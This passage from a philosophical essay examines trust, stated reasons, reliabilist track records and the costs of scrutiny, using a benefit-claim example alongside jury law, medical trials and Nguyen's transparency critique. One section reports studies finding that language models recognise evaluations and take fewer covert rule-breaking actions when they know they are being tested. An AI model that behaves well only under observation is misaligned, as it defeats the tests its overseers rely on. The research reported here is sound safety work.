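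Courts that follow precedent have formalised this test. According to Stevens (2020) in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, a court with an applicable precedent must either follow it or find a sufficiently good reason to distinguish the new case.

The American Legal Realists doubted that this constrains judges much. According to *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an essay on precedent, they thought that judges typically prefer an outcome on other grounds and then choose the precedents that justify it. Keane could do something similar, since he can always find some difference between two claimants. But each difference he relies on is another commitment, and the more cases he decides, the harder it may be to find one that doesn't contradict something he has already written. It would be easier for him to write that he "considered all the evidence", which commits him to almost nothing.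 The test therefore works only if he gives specific reasons and somebody can compare his decisions. Joan wouldn't normally see Doyle's file, but Vredenburgh's free experts could make the comparison, since they would see many claimants' cases.

Commitments can also do harm. Fuller imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. That crossing is no different from the others on the line, so the court's reason applies to all of them. But building underpasses at all of them might kill more people than it saves, for instance through blasting accidents. Fuller called problems like this polycentric, because each part of the decision changes what is right for the other parts, and he thought courts handle them badly. Dividing a fixed budget among services for all disabled people is probably polycentric, but Joan's claim mostly isn't, because how far she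 can walk does not depend on how far anyone else can.

### Juries give no reasons

In many countries, juries decide the most serious criminal cases, answering "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons. This is awkward for anyone who thinks trust requires reasons. The European Court of Human Rights (2010) considered the issue in *Taxquet v. Belgium*. A Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering an honorary minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner, and he complained that he could not tell why it had found him guilty.

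The trial had lasted more than two months and had eight defendants. The judge put thirty-two questions to the jury. Four concerned Taxquet, and the jury answered "yes" to all four. The questions used identical wording for every defendant and mentioned no specific circumstances. In 2009 a smaller panel of the court had ruled in Taxquet's favour, holding that he needed at least a summary of the main reasons for his conviction. This alarmed governments with jury systems. Ireland's government told the court that its people had confidence in juries and that nobody had ever complained of a lack of transparency.

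The Grand Chamber, which rehears the court's most important cases, also found unanimously for Taxquet, but on narrower grounds. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not require jurors to give reasons. It does require that the accused, and the public, be able to understand the verdict, as a protection against arbitrariness. Where a jury gives no reasons, other safeguards can make up for them. The court named three:

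- The judge can give the jurors directions on the law or the evidence.
- The judge can put precise questions to them, so that the answers form a framework for the verdict.
- The accused may be able to appeal.

In an earlier French case, against Maurice Papon, the jury had answered 768 questions, and the court had found them precise enough to offset the lack of reasons. The four questions about Taxquet were too imprecise to do this. The indictment did not specify which evidence the prosecution could use against him, and Belgium allowed appeals only on points of law. He could not tell why the jury had found premeditation, or how it saw his role compared with the other defendants'. Six years later, in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the court found the safeguards around another unexplained Belgian jury verdict adequate.

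We should be careful about drawing broad philosophical conclusions from this ruling, because the court was setting a minimum standard for countries with very different legal traditions and said that standardising them was not its task. Its test is also weaker than the one Vredenburgh would apply, since a person can understand a verdict without having any way to challenge it. Still, the safeguards provide some of what stated reasons would. A defendant can question the evidence before the verdict, when his own knowledge is most useful, and precise questions to the jury let him see which factual findings the verdict rests on. But the safeguards can't supply commitment, because the jury disbands after the trial and its verdict does not bind the next jury.

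It is unclear whether having someone else write the reasons is an improvement. After the 2009 ruling, Norway's Supreme Court began to require judges, in exceptional cases, to explain jury convictions without the jurors' help. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the Grand Chamber's result in *Taxquet*, doubted that reasons written by people who were not in the deliberations would reflect what the jurors thought.

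### An oracle that is always right

Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours* reports that in 2001 the English judge Lord Justice Auld referred to the jury's "oracular verdict". Juries make mistakes, so a true oracle would be a harder test of whether trust depends on reasons people can question. Suppose the department replaces its program with one that is never wrong about who meets its rules. Joan sends in her papers and gets the answer "no", and nobody can find out how the program reached it.

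If Joan knows that the oracle is never wrong, she has all the evidence she needs to believe that she doesn't meet the rules. Questioning the decision cannot uncover a mistake, because there is none, and comparing her case with Doyle's cannot uncover an inconsistency unless the rules themselves are inconsistent. Reasons are therefore not the only possible evidence that a decision is right. But inspection is still necessary, because somebody would have to check many of the oracle's answers before Joan could know that it was reliable.

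The oracle gives her no way to contest the rules. It may be right that she fails the department's test even if the test is bad. If the department keeps the test secret, she cannot argue that a single good morning should count for less. She also doesn't know what would have to change to make applying again worthwhile.

Lazar would add that accurate decisions can still lack legitimacy. He thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same is true of a community that governs itself by means it cannot understand.

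Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to one that can be explained but works less well. But doctors can test a treatment in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and share an interest with them. Lazar thinks these conditions are often absent when governments and companies use software to exercise power. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, is less hopeful about explanations. She argues that the ones people want may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes.

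The department could supply much of what is missing without understanding the oracle. It could publish its rules, let parliament debate them and show who authorised the oracle's use. It could also borrow the court's remedy from *Taxquet* and ask the oracle a series of precise questions, such as whether Joan can walk fifty metres and whether she could do it again the same day. The oracle still wouldn't explain its answers, but Joan would know which condition she had failed and could dispute whether it should be a condition.

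Suppose the department refused to do any of this, and Joan had to choose between the silent oracle and officials who explain themselves. On the earlier figures, 18 of every 400 refusals by those officials would be wrong and go unchallenged, even if every justified appeal succeeded. If she cared only about getting the right answer, she should choose the oracle. The department would still owe her an explanation, and she might refuse to trust it without one, but she could believe the oracle's answer.

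## Trust that rests on a good record

Joan could believe the silent oracle only because somebody had checked many of its answers. Some people think this kind of evidence is generally enough for trust. In their view, if a decision-maker has usually been right in cases like hers, she may accept the next decision without hearing any reasons or knowing whether anyone would punish a mistake. The record gives her the grounds for belief that sanctions and questioning were supposed to provide.

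### Reliable processes

The theory behind this view is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. As Durán and Formanek state it, people are justified in believing something if the belief comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. They don't have to understand the process. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a friend's face, but people are nearly always right when they do, so they are justified in believing that the friend has arrived when they see that face.

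On the traditional version of the theory, people don't have to know that a process is reliable to be justified in believing its results. If the department's program is accurate, Joan is justified in believing its letter even though she has never seen any evidence of its accuracy. That may be a correct account of justification, but someone deciding whether to appeal needs a way to find out whether the program is reliable.

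Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He discussed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records. He thought past records might be the best source. Laypeople can follow only part of an argument between experts, and a smooth debater may look better informed than he is. The number of experts who agree is misleading when they have copied each other. If a thousand followers believe whatever a guru says, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

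Goldman argued that people who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still check her record, because a statement that is beyond them at one time can be obvious to them later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who couldn't have made them can infer that she knows something they don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor chooses a medicine.

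Once laypeople have identified a few experts by their records, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman didn't think this worked in every case. A juror listening to two rival expert witnesses cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each has been right.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

People have trusted many medical treatments on results alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without understanding how it worked. They have also used lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods, and how it works is still uncertain.

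Good explanations, meanwhile, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although someone had a reason to expect each one to work.

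Defenders of opaque diagnostic software conclude from this history that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation, and that a hospital that insists on explanations will miss more diagnoses. Suppose 100 of the people a clinic scans have cancer. An opaque program finds 95 of them, and a simpler one that doctors can follow finds 90. If the clinic chooses the simpler program, it misses five more cancers, and its patients are worse off unless that program helps them in some other way.

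The usual counterexample is a program that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked people with asthma as lower risk than others. The ranking matched the data, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. But doctors who used it to decide whom to send home could have killed asthmatic patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

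A reliabilist can reply that the program correctly predicted who dies given the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without that care, and a record supports only the uses that have been tested. This reply is fair, but the missing test would have meant withholding intensive care from asthmatics. Reading the model exposed the danger without that experiment.

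### What counts as a sign of reliability

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They call the result computational reliabilism. It accepts four sources of evidence that a program is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
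- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely about when it would peak, though one put the share of people affected 5–10% higher.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, from which programmers learn which techniques to keep.
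- Expert knowledge, both in choosing the assumptions and in judging whether the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion alone a rather weak source of evidence and mathematical checks a stronger one. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends the approach to machine learning and regroups the evidence under three headings: technical performance, the scientific concepts and knowledge built into the program, and the debates in which researchers accept or reject its results.

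He also denied that a good track record is enough to make a system reliable, and one of his examples shows why. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. It sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the program had found a real pattern in the original photographs. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts as well as on what the person did, so facial features such as the curve of a mouth cannot settle it. Durán adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the program's settings. The program's accuracy is therefore evidence of a pattern in those photographs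 and labels, but poor evidence of a stranger's character.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied computational reliabilism to medicine and argued against transparency as the alternative. Suppose one program diagnoses melanoma from a skin image, and a second produces a heat map of the parts of the image that led to the diagnosis. In their view, transparency has only moved the problem, because the doctor now has to believe that the heat map is correct, and the second program may be as hard to follow as the first. They still held that a reliable diagnosis is not enough to justify treatment, because doctors must also deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. When critics objected to the list of reliability indicators, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, replied that the list could be extended and that different indicators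 give different degrees of trust.

Some of these indicators are forms of inspection. Verifying a program can mean examining its code, and judging its assumptions requires knowing what they are. So under computational reliabilism, nobody has to trace how the program reached Joan's refusal, but somebody should still have examined how the department built and tested it.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

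If Keane refuses a claim, nobody asks to see the activity in his brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that demanding to see the inner workings of software applies a double standard, perhaps because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People justify what they do by talking about their beliefs and aims, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour in these terms the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think we should want the same sort of explanation from a decision tool, for instance that the program refused Joan's claim because it gave most weight to the sixty-metre walk. A list of the program's internal settings would be less useful than this explanation, and it would be more than we ask of Keane.

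Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is justified in some situations, and discussed automated transport. The benefit case suggests several reasons to agree with them. Joan knows roughly how officials go wrong, because she has been tired, hurried and prejudiced herself. She has no such feel for a program, which may change its answer because of a detail no person would think relevant. A fault in the program also affects every office that uses it, whereas a fault in Keane's thinking affects the files on his desk. Engineers who find the program's fault can repair it everywhere at once, which is a benefit that inspecting Keane's reasoning wouldn't have.

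Zerilli and colleagues are right that opacity alone can't disqualify a machine, because it would then disqualify Keane too. But treating the two equally means having enough evidence to be equally sure of each, and we may need more evidence about the machine because we start out knowing much more about how people fail. Someone could also accept that there is a double standard and demand more from Keane.

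### How long a record has to be

Suppose the department checks n of the program's decisions, chosen independently, and finds no mistakes. Let f be the true failure rate. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − f)ⁿ. We can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and so

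f ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n cases without a mistake give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A clean run of 300 cases supports a rate below about 1%, because a program that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a mistake only 4.9% of the time. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the department needs about 300,000 clean cases. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the department would then need about 475 cases to support a rate below 1%.

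How many cases are enough depends on what is at stake. With G for the gain and L for the loss, as before, Coleman's threshold requires a failure rate below G/(G + L). Setting 3/n equal to this gives

n = 3(1 + L/G)

The record has to grow roughly in proportion to the loss.

| Case | Loss divided by gain | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan deciding whether to accept a refusal | 9 | 10% | 30 |
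| Hambros lending to the shipowner | about 100 | about 1% | about 300 |
| A disaster 100,000 times as large as the usual gain | 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The first row supports the reliabilists' view. If an examiner picked 30 of the program's refusals at random and found them all correct, Joan could reasonably accept hers without knowing anything about how the program works. The check would take perhaps a week.

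### When the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the checked ones. Joan's back is better on some days than on others. If only 5% of claimants have conditions that vary like this, a sample of 300 refusals will contain about 15 of them. Even if the checks find no failures among those 15, Joan can rule out only failure rates above about 18%, which is nearly twice what she can accept. The program could therefore have an impressive overall record and still be bad at cases like hers.

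Conditions can also change after the checking ends. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket travelled sideways faster than the old one, and its speed was too large a number for the space the software had to store it. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have made the software's record longer without making it any more relevant to Ariane 5. Durán notes that a formal check of the code would have found the error. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post on judging experts, similarly argues that looking at how experts reach their answers helps us estimate how far their skill extends beyond the cases we have seen.

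Rare disasters are hard to rule out from a record, even when nothing changes. If the department checks 50 decisions a week, it will take 115 years to check 300,000. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe by calculating the loads, because they know enough about steel and concrete to do without a long record of that particular design. Understanding is most valuable in such cases, though a reliabilist can fairly add that engineers trust their calculations because earlier ones worked.

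The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a related objection to judging algorithms by how often they are right. If a face-matching program that had always identified the right suspect then picked out an innocent person, its success rate would hardly change, but Humphreys thought that one sufficiently serious mistake could be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that we can set conditions for suspending or revising our confidence. Durán thus defends computational reliabilism but gives up the simpler idea that a high success rate is enough.

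### Systems that recognise a test

A record is also misleading if a system behaves differently while somebody is checking it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Suppose a program recognises 90% of tests and makes no mistakes in them, but otherwise fails 10% of the time. It will fail about 1% of tests, however many the examiner runs, but 10% of the time in real use. Applying the rule of three to more of these tests would only make the examiner more confident of the wrong failure rate.

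Large language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

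Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning traces, the text they write before answering, often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of being tested and more if they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

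In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's safety testing, that the outside testers Apollo Research had met the same problem. In preliminary work, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour, but it concerns the inference reliabilists need, from good conduct in tests to good conduct elsewhere.

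Examiners can avoid the problem by sampling decisions the system has already made in real use. The department could do this with last month's refusals, because it can still pay any claimant who was wrongly refused. Sampling past decisions is too late when a single mistake would be a catastrophe.

### Checking the product

Sometimes we can check a result directly, without judging whoever produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, regardless of who wrote it or how reliable the author has been.

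Readers of a formal proof still have to trust that the checking program works, though many people can examine it and use it on other proofs. Somebody must also check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For the manuscripts without formal proofs, readers still have to judge the author or work through the argument themselves, and OpenAI warned that those results could contain errors.

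A computer could check the arithmetic of a payment, or whether an official applied a rule about dates, but it could not fully check Joan's refusal letter. No formal rule settles how to weigh a single walk with a stick against three days in bed, and applying even a perfect rule would require true facts about her back, which no proof can supply.

Checking a judgment by waiting for the result, as with Goldman's eclipse, often fails too. If a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail, nobody will learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. A bank that turns down a borrower never finds out whether she would have repaid. Mistaken refusals therefore stay hidden, and a decision-maker can build up a good-looking record by refusing too often.

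### Who compiled the record

Somebody had to decide which of the program's answers were correct. Suppose the department counts every refusal as correct unless a tribunal overturns it. On the earlier figures for unknown officials, 90 of every 400 refusals were wrong. If one in five of the wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the tribunal overturns 18 refusals, and the department can announce that 95.5% of its refusals are correct when the true figure is 77.5%. The department hasn't invented any numbers, and Joan couldn't detect the problem from the announcement.

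Those who pay for a record can also influence it. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a patient who sees only the published conclusions can't tell how much it explains.

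People who insist on accountability can object that even if Joan doesn't need to question the program, she needs a reason to believe whoever compiled its record. If her reason is that they must show the data, answer questions and face consequences for cheating, then her trust in the program still depends on their accountability.

Traditional reliabilism holds that a reliable record justifies belief whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable. Durán and Formanek think science requires more. They argue that researchers who rely on a method of checking should be able to give reasons for relying on it, so each result must have a chain of reliable methods behind it. They admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

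A better reply for reliabilists is that compilers have records too. Laypeople can check some of these records directly, as they can check an almanac by looking at the sky. Where they can't, they can compare compilers who have different interests. If the department and a disability charity each checked 100 randomly chosen refusals and found similar error rates, Joan would have good evidence even if neither had to answer to anyone.

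Often nobody compiles a second record, and then the objection succeeds. Joan needs the department's examiner to be accountable to somebody, much as people who rely on AI developers' safety tests may need outside auditors. But this demand is smaller than the one reliabilists set out to resist. One accountable examiner can serve every claimant in the country. He has to explain how he chose and marked the refusals, but he can do that without knowing how the program reached them.

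## The case that scrutiny damages trust and judgement

So far we have mostly assumed that checking Keane's decisions either improves them or leaves them unchanged. Critics of scrutiny think it often makes decisions worse, because people who must justify themselves to outsiders start doing whatever outsiders can understand. Some add that checking on people is incompatible with trusting them.

### Evasive statements and targets

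In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill criticised the drive to make British public services more open and accountable. She thought that openness encourages evasion. Head teachers and employers who know that everything they write will become public may write bland, uninformative reports and references. People call this political correctness, but she thought "self-censorship" or "deception" would be more accurate. In the benefit case, a physiotherapist who knows that Joan will read her report may leave out her doubts about how much Joan could manage, which leaves the tribunal with less evidence.

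O'Neill also complained about targets. Teachers aim to teach and nurses to care for patients, and meeting a target is not the same as doing either. Managers choose measures that are easy to count, and professionals respond to them. Schools have a reason to choose an exam board with easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse. Hospitals have a reason to concentrate on the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Record-keeping also takes time from the work. O'Neill said that preparing a case had become so demanding that the police could prepare fewer cases and bring fewer criminals to court.

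She also argued that the new accountability had failed by its own standard, since people reported less trust in the years when governments were demanding more accountability. This is her weakest argument, because she had said herself that polls are poor evidence of how much people trust, and if trust did fall, that may be why governments demanded more accountability. Her argument about perverse incentives doesn't depend on the polls.

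### Intelligent accountability

O'Neill proposed "intelligent accountability" rather than an end to accountability. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting, and would not have to reduce everything they do to a standard set of indicators. Professionals would explain their successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to judge the explanations, and those people would report their findings.

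O'Neill warned in her 2009 lecture that what helps to hold an institution to account may not help outsiders decide whether to trust it. A full account may be too complex for most readers, while a simplified one can mislead them. For example, a league table that counts exam passes treats a good mark in one subject as equal to a good mark in any other.

Suppose Joan's department stopped counting how many files Keane closes and instead had an experienced official from another region read twenty of his decisions a year, question him about the doubtful ones and publish a short report on his office. This would cost more than counting, and Joan would have to trust the visiting official's judgement. O'Neill accepted this kind of dependence. She thought we have to trust at some point, because no system can provide complete guarantees.

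### Reasons that outsiders cannot assess

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), argued that O'Neill had underestimated the harm. She worried that experts would invent reasons for public consumption, but he thinks that scrutiny can also change what they do. He concentrates on what he calls public transparency, in which experts open their work to assessment by the public or its non-expert representatives. His "epistemic intrusion" argument has four steps:

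1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications in terms that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Some reasons are fully explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's reasons for rejecting a study. Others are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention, although she may be unable to state a rule she followed. Nguyen denies that this view is elitist, since a nuclear scientist is probably a layperson about carpentry and art history. Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of training.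 A scientist who now runs a company may be able to follow her researchers' reasoning but be too busy to do so.

Suppose Keane has read thousands of claims and can usually tell from the way people describe a bad day whether they could repeat a walk. His manager has never decided a claim and accepts only measured distances. Nguyen distinguishes three effects that this pressure could have:

- **Deception.** Keane awards Joan the benefit on his own judgement, then picks a measurement from the file and writes that he relied on it.
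- **Limitation.** Keane thinks Joan qualifies, but he refuses her because no measurement supports an award.
- **Guidance.** Keane stops considering how people describe their bad days and decides every claim by the measured distance.

Deception is possible only while the overseers have to take the expert's word. Once they can check the measurements themselves, the expert has to limit what he does. Guidance is the most damaging because the expert stops using his expertise. Nguyen cites the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them. At first, administrators weighed their school's rank against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to have adopted the ranking as their main goal.

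This is another possible explanation for Keane's original letter. The sixty metres was the only part of the physiotherapist's account that he could defend with a number. Deciding how much the stick and the lying down should count would have required judgement. The demand for checkable reasons was meant to protect Joan from arbitrary decisions, but it could have led Keane to give a bad reason.

### The arts funder and the engineers

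One of Nguyen's cases comes from the sociologist Jennifer Lena's history of the American arts. In the early years of the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts funder, politicians suspected it of corruption and nepotism. Its overseers in Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it funded had done poorly at the box office. The endowment could have replied that a play was daring or groundbreaking. But a politician without expertise in theatre couldn't tell a sincere judgement from an excuse for giving money to friends, while anyone could understand ticket sales.

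Ticket sales were also public, so the endowment could not misreport them. Nguyen imagines that it might have considered only plays that were likely to sell reasonably well and chosen the best of those, which would be limitation. Or it might have started choosing plays for their likely sales, which would be guidance. The case is evidence of the pressure on the endowment, but these responses are hypothetical. Ticket sales were a poor measure anyway, because a play that would sell out without a grant needs public money less.

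The United States Army Corps of Engineers is a better example, because its engineers changed how they worked under oversight. According to the historian Theodore Porter, whose account Nguyen uses, they chose projects for over a century without cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's estimated financial benefits with its costs. They weighed several kinds of value and described them in words. Then Congress began to oversee the engineers directly, and members of Congress kept accusing them of favouring projects in particular states. The engineers could not refute these accusations by citing their experience, so they began to produce cost-benefit analyses. Porter rejected the simpler explanation that engineers like numbers, because they had worked without these analyses for so long.

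Congress could audit the calculations, but they tended to leave out anything without a price. If a reservoir would flood a village, for example, they could include the market value of the houses but not what the village meant to the people who lived there. The engineers eventually used the calculations as their main guide in making decisions, as well as to defend those decisions.

This history supports Nguyen's claim that outside pressure can change expert decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions got worse. Some of the accusations of favouritism may have been true, and favouritism is harder to hide in a calculation that others can check. To know whether the country gained or lost, we would need to compare the projects the engineers chose before and after the change. Experiments and formal models of monitoring can address the question more directly.

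### Reasons that depend on shared experience

Nguyen's second argument concerns reasons that only members of a community can fully appreciate, because appreciating them requires shared experience. He calls these reasons intimate. Outsiders may understand the words without seeing how much the reason should count. If the community has to justify its actions to outsiders, it comes under pressure to hide such reasons or stop acting on them.

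Nguyen gives an example adapted from his own experience. A university funded a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and staffed it with members and allies of that community. The staff wanted to create spaces that only those students could enter, and needed the administration's approval. The administrators thought avoiding a discriminatory practice mattered much more than the reasons for the spaces. In Nguyen's view, they understood those reasons in a minimal sense but did not appreciate their force in the way that people who had lived with harassment did. The university had chosen the staff for their understanding, then gave it little weight when overseeing their work.

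This argument is harder to assess than the first. The administrators may have appreciated the reasons and still disagreed. Any group that dislikes questions can also claim that outsiders wouldn't understand the answers, and the staff of Joan's department could say this about their own habits. Nguyen only sketches the argument, and acknowledges that many theories treat reasons as essentially public.

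In the benefit case, the argument helps the claimant more than the official. The application form asks how many metres Joan can walk. She and other people with fluctuating pain know that no single number is accurate, but she has to give one, and the department then treats it as her account of her condition. The department is the outsider here, and its demand for simple terms distorts what she can tell it.

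### Which kinds of openness do harm

In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), the philosopher Hanna Metzen distinguished disclosing information from publicity, which means making it understandable to a particular audience, and from accountability, which means responding to that audience's criticism and perhaps facing sanctions. Someone can disclose information by publishing a spreadsheet, for example, without having to explain it to anyone. Metzen argued that Nguyen's objections apply to publicity, because having to explain things to laypeople puts experts under pressure to find lay reasons.

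If experts disclose a financial interest without explaining how it affected their advice, the public may only become suspicious, even when the advice was sound. The experts may also feel freer to give biased advice because they have warned everyone. Accountability can expose experts to unfair attacks. After someone leaked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, climate sceptics accused the scientists of fraud, and laypeople had difficulty judging the accusation. Scientists who expect such attacks may understate their conclusions. Metzen notes that others blame the damage from the leaked emails on too little openness. She treats all these harms as plausible risks and their frequency as an empirical question.

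Ben Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, objected to the idea that medical experts earn trust by being transparent. He was answering three ethicists who had argued that experts should acknowledge uncertainty, disagreement and value judgements. Almassi thinks the image of a glass wall, through which outsiders can see for themselves, hides their need for experts to interpret what they see. One of his examples is Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research linked vaccines to autism. A doctor who brings him up with parents who have no worries may waste the appointment or make Wakefield's claim seem respectable. But if the parents are already afraid, ignoring the subject won't remove their fear, so no general rule about disclosing disagreement is right for both families.

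Almassi is probably right about this, but his approach makes patients more dependent on their doctors, who decide what to leave out as well as what to recommend. He accepts that letting people inspect experts' work directly may be appropriate where they have no reason to trust how the experts would present it.

### Does trusting people exclude checking on them?

A more radical objection is that scrutiny replaces trust and so can't support it. Baier thought that to trust people is to give them discretion, which includes the opportunity to do harm. Almassi infers that someone who insists on transparency may not trust the other person. Baier contrasted ordinary trust with contracts, which state in advance what each party must do and what happens if they don't. Contracts let suspicious strangers cooperate with little risk, but only in ways they have foreseen. Nguyen adds that when we replace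 discretion with oversight in terms we understand, we lose much of the benefit of relying on people whose skills exceed our own.

Other accounts of trust support the same conclusion. In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), the philosopher Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence, which leads us to interpret their actions favourably. In another paper, *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen described it as relying on something without asking whether it will let us down. A climber who trusts her rope, for example, climbs without wondering whether it will hold. On either account, Joan doesn't trust Keane if she searches every letter from him for signs of dishonesty.

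But the climber can inspect the rope on the ground and still have an unquestioning attitude toward it while she climbs.

It also matters who does the checking. If Joan paid an investigator to follow Keane, she would show that she distrusted him. But when the tribunal samples a few files from every official, it singles nobody out, as with the charity's two signatures. Joan doesn't have to think about the sampling when she reads Keane's letter. She could trust him completely and still support the sampling, because other claimants may have less reason to trust their own officials. Keane could support it too, since a reviewer can catch honest mistakes he would want to correct.

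A critic might reply that Joan then trusts the tribunal and merely relies on Keane. This is true if she would lose confidence in him as soon as the sampling stopped. If she would still rely on his conscience, she trusts him too, and the tribunal is an additional safeguard.

Even if checking did exclude trust, that wouldn't mean people should trust without checks. Madoff's investors could have trusted him without question and still lost their money. Joan needs some evidence about Keane to be justified in putting her doubts aside, and other people's checks may provide it.

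### When scrutiny is worth its cost

Nguyen still thinks scrutiny can be justified, and that it is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. He accepts that political leaders will usually need it, and that simple numbers can expose a bias that experts mistake for good judgement. For example, philosophy departments used to hire largely on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy". This helped to keep the profession dominated by white men, and it took simple counts to demonstrate the problem.

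We can put this trade-off into figures. Suppose, as before, that careful officials who use their own judgement are right about 95% of refusals and careless ones about 60%. The department could instead make everyone follow a simple rule that any outsider can check. Suppose the rule gets 85% right, whoever applies it. If c is the share of officials who are careless, the rule does better when

95 − 35c < 85

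which means when c is above 2/7, or about 29%. With half of the officials careless, judgement gets 77.5% right, so the department should impose the rule. With one in ten careless, judgement gets 91.5% right, and the rule would cause more mistakes than it prevented. The answer also depends on how much of the expertise a simple rule can capture. If the rule were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth imposing only if more than 71% of officials were careless.

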